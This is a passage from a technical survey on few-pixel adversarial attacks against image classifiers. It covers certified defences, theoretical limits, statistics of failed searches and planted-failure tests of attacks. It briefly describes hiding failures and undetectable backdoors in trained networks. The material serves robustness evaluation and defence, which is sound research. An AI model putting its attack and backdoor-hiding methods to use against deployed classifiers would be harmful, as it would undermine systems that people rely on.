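Suppose 42 networks vote "seven", 16 vote "one" and two vote for other digits. Each shifted vote can reduce the lead of 26 by two, so after 12 changed pixels "seven" still leads by at least 30 to 28. A thirteenth could produce a tie, which would go to "one" because the classifier favours the lower digit, so the certificate is 12 pixels. The method is deterministic, so there is no sampling error. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes about 7 milliseconds instead of 5 seconds. Hammoudeh and Lowd got their best results by adding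 a run-off, in which every network chooses between the two leading classes.

| Method | MNIST: median certificate | MNIST: accuracy | CIFAR-10: median certificate | CIFAR-10: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, Levine and Feizi | 8 | 96.7% | 7 | 78.3% |
| Ablation, with the certificate of Jia and colleagues | 10 | 93.1% | 10 | 64.7% |
| Separate pixel sets, fewer networks | 10 | 96.1% | 10 | 75.0% |
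| Separate pixel sets, more networks | 12 | 87.2% | 13 | 62.4% |

At a median guarantee of ten pixels, classifiers that use separate pixel sets are more accurate than those that use ablation on both collections. With 180 networks, Hammoudeh and Lowd certified 41.6% of CIFAR-10 images at 24 pixels. The patch attack showed that sTRADES has a robust accuracy of at most about 47% at 20 pixels, so the certified classifier may be nearly as robust as sTRADES, or more so. But it is far less accurate on unaltered images.

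*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) describes Box-NN, a classifier that doesn't use votes. It stores a set of labelled boxes, each of which gives every pixel a range of brightness. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their range, and the image gets the label of the nearest box. If a digit is 5 pixels from the nearest "seven" box and 32 from the nearest box with any other label, changing 13 pixels can at worst make these distances 18 and 19, so the label is still "seven".

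Box-NN reached a median certificate of 13 pixels on MNIST and 22 on Fashion-MNIST, where the original ablation method reached 16. At small budgets, its certified accuracy is lower than that of some other methods. Pal and colleagues found the boxes hard to train on more complicated images, so they report no results for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) extends the voting approach to attackers with limits on both the number of pixels and the size of the change, and includes ablation as a special case. The limit on size makes its certificates weaker than a guarantee against arbitrary recolouring.

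### A picture halfway between two classes

No design can raise the guarantee indefinitely. Suppose a picture of a frog and a picture of a truck differ in M pixels. Copying the truck's colours into the frog picture at half of those pixels, rounded up, produces a mixed picture that differs from each original by at most that many pixels. To be robust to that many changes on both originals, a classifier would have to call the mixed picture both a frog and a truck. It can give only one answer, so it fails for at least one of them.

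If a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 7 differ in 41 pixels, no classifier can be robust on both at N = 21. Two pictures with V pixels each can differ in at most V pixels, so at N = V/2 no classifier can be robust on both pictures in any pair from different classes. That is 392 pixels for an MNIST digit and 512 for a CIFAR-10 picture. At this budget, all the images on which a classifier is robust must belong to one class. With ten equally common classes, it can therefore be robust on at most 10% of images, the same limit as against an attacker who can turn every picture grey.

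When N equals V, a classifier that is robust for even one image must give every possible image the same label, so it misclassifies every image of every other class.

For a fixed list of images, the halfway argument gives the exact limit. If every two images from different classes differ in more than 2N pixels, their L0 balls don't overlap, and a classifier can give each ball its correct answer. If some such pair differs in 2N pixels or fewer, no classifier can be robust for both. Pal and colleagues prove the first of these results for whole distributions of images, allowing a small share to come too close to another class. Their proof shows that a robust classifier exists, but not that training can find one.

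Two photographs probably differ in nearly all of their pixels, so for photographs this limit is far above what current methods can certify. For digits, human judgement sets a lower limit. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes a test in which 40 people classified ordinary MNIST digits mixed with digits altered to look like a different number. Tramèr and colleagues note that changing 25 pixels can be enough to change the number people see.

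If both the original and the altered digit count as correct examples of their classes, the halfway argument rules out robustness at N = 13 for both. The best median certificates on MNIST are 12 and 13, so there may be little room for improvement on some digits. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar limit for text, called the Human Bound, and notes that a certificate can exceed it. Such a certificate is mathematically valid but guarantees a wrong answer for some inputs.

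### Are few-pixel failures inevitable in large pictures?

Two papers from 2018 use geometry to argue that much smaller budgets can defeat every classifier. Suppose each of a picture's 784 pixels is black or white at random, and a classifier labels the picture "light" if more than half are white and "dark" otherwise. The number of white pixels averages 392, with a standard deviation of 14. About 95% of pictures are within 28 pixels of that average, and changing at most 29 pixels in any of them flips the label. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point is close to any set that isn't very small, an effect mathematicians call concentration of measure.

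Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, apply this to any classifier and any class that it assigns to at most half of all possible pictures. Let U be the highest density of the class, measured relative to pictures in which every brightness is equally likely at every pixel. For a greyscale picture with V pixels drawn from the class, the probability that the classifier gets it wrong, or that N changes can move it to another class, is at least

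$$1 - 2U e^{-N^2/V}.$$

The pictures that the classifier assigns to other classes fill at least half the space. By a known inequality, at most $2e^{-N^2/V}$ of the space is more than N changes away from all of them. Only pictures in that region are safe, and since the density is never above U, the chance of drawing one is at most U times the region's volume.

If U is 1, so that the class consists of pure noise, changing 56 pixels is enough for at least 96% of the pictures at V = 784. At 224 × 224 pixels, 448 changes are enough, or 0.9% of the picture. This number grows with the square root of V, so it is a smaller share of a larger picture.

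Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) show in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that if the pixels are independent, most pictures are close to one that the classifier already gets wrong. For a classifier with a 1% error rate on 784-pixel pictures, the inequality they use implies that changing at most 65 pixels is enough to reach such a picture from half of all pictures, and at most 85 from 99% of them. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) adds that an attacker can find such changes in polynomial time, so under these assumptions the difficulty of the search offers no lasting protection.

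The two results define failure differently, as *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explains. Shafahi and colleagues count any altered picture that the classifier puts in another class, even if the changes have altered what it shows. Mahloujifar and colleagues compare the classifier's answer with the true class of the altered picture, so every successful attack is a real error.

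It is doubtful whether either result applies to photographs, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent and a class of photographs fills only a tiny part of the space. If just 100 of a digit's 784 pixels always stay within the darkest tenth of the brightness range, U is at least 10¹⁰⁰, and the formula of Shafahi and colleagues does not guarantee any failures until N reaches 426. The halfway argument already rules out robustness at N = 392.

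Shafahi and colleagues discuss this weakness themselves, using the example of digits enlarged by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Enlarging the digits increases the number of pixels, but it also increases U, and the digits do not become fundamentally easier to attack. In their experiments, which measured Euclidean length, CIFAR-10 pictures were much easier to attack than enlarged digits with about as many entries. They conclude that the complexity of the pictures matters more than their size, and that nobody can know the exact limits for real images.

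A further objection is that the theorem covers every way of assigning classes to pictures, including a person's. People can still recognise a frog after a few pixels have changed, so photographs presumably don't meet the conditions under which failure is inevitable. Pal and colleagues formalise this argument by proving that if any classifier is robust to N changes, nearly all of at least one class must lie in a region whose volume is at most a constant times $e^{-N^2/V}$. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) had made the same argument for changes of small Euclidean length.

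The answer therefore depends on how concentrated real images are, and there is little evidence about this for few-pixel changes. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for estimating concentration from a collection of images, but applies it only to max-norm and Euclidean changes.

Researchers know the exact limits only for artificial data. *Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) studies two classes whose inputs follow bell curves with different averages. In some cases, as the total number of entries in each input grows, there is a sharp threshold for how many the attacker can change. Below this threshold, a classifier can completely cancel the attack, partly by discarding extreme values. Above it, no classifier does better than a naive one. *Binary Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attacks for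 General Noise Distribution* (2022) finds a similar threshold for other kinds of noise.

### Attacking a classifier that has a certificate

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* notes that a certificate gives a lower bound on the number of pixels an attacker needs to change, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. Levine and Feizi measured both for their MNIST classifier. The median certificate was 8 pixels, while an attack that used only the classifier's scores needed a median of 31. Among the classifiers that Schott and colleagues had tested with the same attack, the highest median was 22.

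The true median is between 8 and 31 pixels, and the upper bound is probably too high. Every query required 10,000 runs of the base classifier, so Levine and Feizi could attack only 275 digits. They also chose an attack that needs no gradients, because the votes have none, and did not adapt it to the defence. A stronger attack could lower the upper bound without changing the certificate. If an attack succeeds with exactly one pixel more than the certificate covers, the certificate gives the exact limit for that image.

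Exhaustive search can also raise the lower bound when each of a classifier's networks uses a separate set of pixels. In the example with 42 votes for "seven" and 16 for "one", a 13-pixel attack has to turn 13 networks from "seven" to "one" by changing a single pixel in each network's set. A tester can check every network separately, trying all 255 other levels of each pixel in its set. This takes 199,920 tries for the whole digit, as many as an ordinary one-pixel search. If fewer than 13 networks can be turned this way, the digit is safe at 13 pixels, one more than can be certified from the votes alone.

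An attack that succeeds within the certified budget contradicts the certificate. For Box-NN or separate pixel sets, one successful attack shows that the proof, its assumptions or the code contains an error. For randomised ablation, the cause may be chance. If each of 1,000 certificates has a 5% chance of error, as many as 50 could be expected to be wrong even if the proof and the code are correct. The classifier may also have drawn an unlucky sample of copies when it classified the altered picture. The tester should therefore classify the altered picture again and recompute the certificate for the original, using many more copies for both. If the contradiction persists, or turns up on far more than 5% of the certified images, chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

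## What does a search that finds nothing show?

What a failed attack shows depends on how the search chose the images it tried.

An exhaustive search that finds nothing proves that no change to the stored pixel levels within the budget causes a wrong answer on that image. A random sample that finds nothing puts an upper limit on the share of permitted images that cause a wrong answer, but the true share may still be above zero. A guided search, such as Sparse-RS or sparse PGD, provides neither a proof nor a limit. It chooses each image based on earlier ones, so the images it tries are not a fair sample, however many there are. Its failure is evidence of robustness only if the search would probably have found a wrong answer had one existed.

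### How much a random sample rules out

Suppose that a share π of the permitted images fail. One random draw misses them with probability 1 − π, and n independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − π)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, consider small drug trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. They set this probability equal to α, the accepted risk of error, and solve for the largest share that is consistent with the result:

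$$\pi_u = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}.$$

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05, and the limit is close to 3/n for large n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 patients, and warns that seeing no side effects does not show that a treatment has none.

A 32 × 32 colour picture has about 17.2 billion one-pixel variants. If a tester draws 200,000 of them at random and none fails, the failing share is below about 3/200,000, or 0.0015%. But 0.0015% of 17.2 billion is about 258,000, so that many failing images could remain, and an attacker needs only one. If two pixels are changed and a random sample of the same size finds no failures, about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ failing images could remain.

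Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. To have a 95% chance of catching such a failure, a tester needs about three billion random draws, or 50 minutes at a million a second. For the same chance of catching a single failure among the 17.2 billion one-pixel variants, the tester needs about 51 billion draws, or 14 hours. Trying every variant once takes 4.8 hours and is certain to find the failure. Sampling takes longer because random draws repeat some variants.

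The limit also covers only the kinds of change the tester draws from, so if every draw uses an extreme colour, the result doesn't cover milder ones. A limit on the failing share is more useful for accidents than for attacks. It can show that a randomly faulty pixel in a camera has less than a 0.0015% chance of causing an error, but an attacker doesn't choose pixels at random. Carlini and colleagues point out that the reverse inference is stronger: if a powerful attacker can't make the system fail, chance is unlikely to do so.

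### How much a failed attack is worth

Let b be the share of images that some permitted change can break, and let s be the chance that the attack succeeds on such an image. If the attack finds nothing, the probability that the image is breakable after all is

$$\frac{b(1-s)}{b(1-s) + (1-b)}.$$

For Nam and Kil's quick one-pixel search on their network f1, b was 2.16% and s was 99.1%, which gives the 0.02% reported earlier. If 90% of images are breakable, as is typical of the defended CIFAR-10 networks at N = 20, an image that survives an attack with an s of 95% still has a 31% chance of being breakable. That chance rises to 82% if s is 50%.

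At 20 pixels nobody can run the full search that would reveal s, so testers have to look for signs that an attack is weak.

### Checks on the attack

Carlini and colleagues recommend a brute-force check with random samples. The tester takes about a hundred images and draws a few hundred thousand random changes for each, starting with large ones. After a change causes an error, the tester tries only smaller ones. For an N-pixel attack, this could mean starting with 200 recoloured pixels and lowering the number after each success. If random draws within the budget break an image that a guided attack missed, the guided attack needs improvement.

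An attack's success rate should not fall as N rises, because the larger L0 balls contain the smaller ones. An attack that breaks fewer images at N = 10 than at N = 5 has missed adversarial images within its ten-pixel budget. The tester can count the five-pixel successes at N = 10 too, but should still find out why the ten-pixel attack missed them.

An attacker with an unlimited budget can replace the whole picture, so the success rate must reach 100% unless the classifier gives every picture the same answer. Carlini and colleagues advise plotting the success rate at increasing budgets until it reaches 100%. On CIFAR-10, the halfway argument can reveal a failed search at a smaller budget, because robust accuracy cannot exceed 10% at N = 512.

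A gradient-free attack should not beat a gradient attack, because an attacker who has the gradient can ignore it. Carlini and colleagues treat a win by the gradient-free attack as strong evidence of gradient masking, and advise comparing the attacks image by image. Such a win is a less reliable sign of masking for N-pixel attacks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that on an undefended CIFAR-10 network at N = 5, Sparse-RS left 6.8% of images unbroken, while the better version of sparse PGD left 8.7%. Nobody had tried to hide that network's gradient, so a two-point lead shows little, but the 40-point lead on sAT is a clear warning not to rely on sparse PGD alone.

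If doubling the number of steps breaks more images, the search stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues note that black-box attacks often need more than 100,000 queries, ten times the usual limit for N-pixel attacks. A stuck search will not break more images with extra steps, so the tester should also add new random starts.

Carlini and colleagues warn against treating their list as sufficient. They think there are probably completely ineffective defences that would pass every check on it.

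A small exhaustive search can also check the results of a gradient attack. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) restricted the changes to between one and six directions, tried a grid of points along them, and ran projected gradient descent within the same directions. On an undefended network, 20 runs of the gradient attack found every breakable picture that any of the methods found. With k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and so makes the scores jump, the grid found 95% of the known breakable pictures, 20 runs of the gradient attack found 91%, and a single run found 63%. The defence had made failures harder to find with gradients but had not removed them.

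It is easy to check a guided search of two pixels against a full search. Two greyscale pixels have 65,536 possible pairs of levels, which a computer can try in less than a tenth of a second. If the full search finds failures that the guided search misses, the guided search is too weak.

### Classifiers with random answers

Even an exhaustive search is weaker evidence if the classifier adds fresh noise on every run. Suppose the classifier gets one altered picture right 99% of the time. A search that runs each picture once will probably record this one as safe. The tester therefore has to run each picture repeatedly. By the rule of three, 300 correct answers in a row put the chance of an error on that picture below about 1%. Testing all one-pixel changes to an MNIST digit this way takes 60 million runs, or about a minute at a million runs a second.

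An attacker can also submit the same picture repeatedly. If the classifier is right with probability p on each run, the chance that it is right t times in a row is pᵗ. If p is 99%, the chance of 100 correct answers in a row is 37%. Lucas and colleagues call this the Nag Factor. They tested it on a classifier that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the picture. The classifier's accuracy fell as the attacker made more attempts when the noise was new each time, but stayed level when the noise was the same.

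Carlini and colleagues recommend repeating each step of the attack several times to get a reliable estimate despite the fresh noise. They also advise fixing the noise at one value first. If the attack fails even then, it is probably not working properly. Once it succeeds, the tester can bring the noise back gradually.

Lucas and colleagues compared fixed and fresh noise in three defences under gradient attack. The choice made almost no difference for the voting classifier with at least five copies, or for a defence that cleans up pictures with an energy-based model. DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and removes it with an image-generating model, kept 67% accuracy with fixed noise, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns, and 88% with fresh noise. Most of DiffPure's measured robustness therefore didn't depend on randomness. The 21 points gained with fresh noise could be real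 protection, or the noise may only have hindered the attack.

With fixed noise, the classifier always gives the same answer to the same picture, so exhaustive search works again. But the resulting proof covers only that noise pattern.

### Planting a failure for the attack to find

The checks so far look for symptoms of a weak attack. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack directly by giving it a classifier that certainly has a failure. For each test picture, they proceed as follows:

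1. Draw random altered pictures, usually 999 inside the defence's limit and one exactly at the limit.
2. Keep the whole network except its last layer, and train a new last layer to put the picture at the limit in one class and the original and the 999 others in another.
3. Skip the test picture if the new layer can't separate the two classes perfectly. If it can, the picture at the limit is a guaranteed adversarial example.
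4. Run the attack that the defence's makers used, and record whether it finds any failure.

Zimmermann and colleagues also run a random attack with a similar number of tries to see how hard the task is. Moving the dividing line between the two classes closer to the planted picture makes the task harder, because fewer pictures are then misclassified. They recommend starting with the hardest setting and easing it until the attack being tested almost always succeeds. If the random attack does about as well at that setting, the attack being tested is probably poor. If no setting gives near-perfect success, it has failed the test.

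Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images and requiring a success rate of at least 95% to pass. The original attacks on eleven of the defences failed the test. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of these, and the team broke the other two. For one, the original attack had found only 4% of the planted failures because part of the network kept changing during the attack. Fixing this and increasing the number of steps from 20 to 75 raised the score to 100% and cut the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defence tries to detect altered pictures, but the original attack had not targeted the detector. An attack on both the classifier and the detector reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

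The original attacks on the remaining two defences passed the test, but these evaluations were also flawed. One attack worked properly, but its users had set it to avoid the classifier's own answer instead of the true one, so when the classifier was wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test can't detect this error because the modified classifier is always right before the attack. For the other defence, the test was too easy, since random draws found over 75% of the planted failures.

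Failing the test is strong evidence that an evaluation can't be trusted, but passing it is weaker evidence that s is high, because natural failures may be harder to find than planted ones. They may also be easier to find, since four of the improved attacks failed the test even though they had broken the defences.

All thirteen defences used a max-norm limit. A tester could adapt the test to a budget of 20 pixels by changing up to 19 random pixels in each of the 999 ordinary pictures and exactly 20 in the planted one.

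### An illustration: two pixels with exact values

No planted-example test can cover every kind of failure. As an invented illustration, take an MNIST digit in which two particular pixels are black, and let A and B be their brightness levels, from 0 to 255. Suppose that whatever happens to the other pixels, the network's margin is

$$m = 1 - 2\max(0,\; u + v - 1),$$

$$u = \max(0,\; 1 - |A - 137|), \qquad v = \max(0,\; 1 - |B - 58|).$$

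Among the stored levels, u is 1 only if A is 137, and v is 1 only if B is 58. The margin is −1 if both conditions hold and 1 in every other stored picture, including those in which only one of the two pixels has its harmful value.

An exhaustive search at N = 1 correctly finds nothing. At N = 2, exactly one of the 20 billion permitted images fails. Margins and gradients can't guide a search to it, because every other permitted image has the same margin and the gradient at the original is zero. Changing one pixel at a time and keeping improvements doesn't help either, because neither pixel lowers the margin on its own.

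A search that tries 10,000 random two-pixel changes has about one chance in two million of finding the failure, and one that changes pixels only to black or white cannot find it. Allowing 20 changed pixels raises the chance to only about one in 10,000, since about one in 105 million such images contains both harmful values. The full search at N = 2 is certain to find the failure within 5.5 hours. In a colour picture with the same kind of trigger, one image in 1.5 × 10²⁰ would fail, so the tester would need a verifier, which works from the network's weights.

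Missing this failure is therefore no reason to reject an attack. A planted-example test should use failures whose pixels also do some harm separately, but passing such a test does not show whether the attack can find triggers like this one.

Even if ordinary training seldom produces such triggers, people can hide failures on purpose. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks nearby. They kept 206 failures that were missed by both AutoAttack and projected gradient descent with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. In the two networks they examined more closely, the hidden inputs were extremely close to the boundary between the two answers, so the region of failure around each was tiny.

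The planted failures were meant to test verifiers, and three well-known verifiers wrongly reported some of the networks as safe. Two of them did so because of an error in how the auto_LiRPA library handled layers that average neighbouring values. The tests limited changes by the max-norm and used inputs of at most 75 numbers, but planted failures are just as useful for checking a verifier when the limit is on the number of pixels changed.

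Testing a classifier that somebody else has trained also has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a classifier can have an adversarial example for every input even though no efficient test can distinguish it from a robust classifier.

### Testing a claim at 1, 2, 5 and 20 pixels

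Before testing, the tester should write down which images the claim covers, whether it includes values between the stored levels, and, if the classifier is randomised, how many wrong answers count as a failure. Once an image fails at one budget, it doesn't need to be tested at larger ones. The times below assume a million images a second, and the first two steps cover only stored levels.

- **N = 1: enumerate.** All 10,000 MNIST test digits take about 33 minutes. A hundred CIFAR-10 pictures take about 20 days, so enumerate a random selection and try the eight extreme colours at every pixel of the rest. For a full search, write: "No change of one pixel to a stored level alters the network's answer on 9,784 of the 10,000 digits." For the other colour pictures, write that no extreme colour caused an error.

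- **N = 2: enumerate a few greyscale images, and search in colour.** One digit takes 5.5 hours, so a verifier may be quicker if the network is small. For colour pictures, try every pair of pixels in extreme colours, which takes 34 seconds each, and then run a guided search that can use other colours. Write: "No pair of pixels in extreme colours causes an error, and a search of other colours found none." Don't call these pictures proved safe.

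- **N = 5: search, then prove.** Use several attacks to find the images that are easy to break, and run a verifier on the rest. Report both limits and the number of undecided images, for example: "Robust accuracy on these images is between 58.3% and 67.3%." If the network is too large for a verifier, report only the upper limit.

- **N = 20: search, and prove only if the classifier was built to give certificates.** Use at least one attack that follows the gradient, one that doesn't, and one that recolours solid patches. Check each with planted failures, and count an image as broken if any attack succeeds. Write: "Robust accuracy at 20 pixels is at most 46.7%", and list the attacks, steps and random starts. Describe the remaining images as "not broken by these attacks", not as "robust to 20 pixels".
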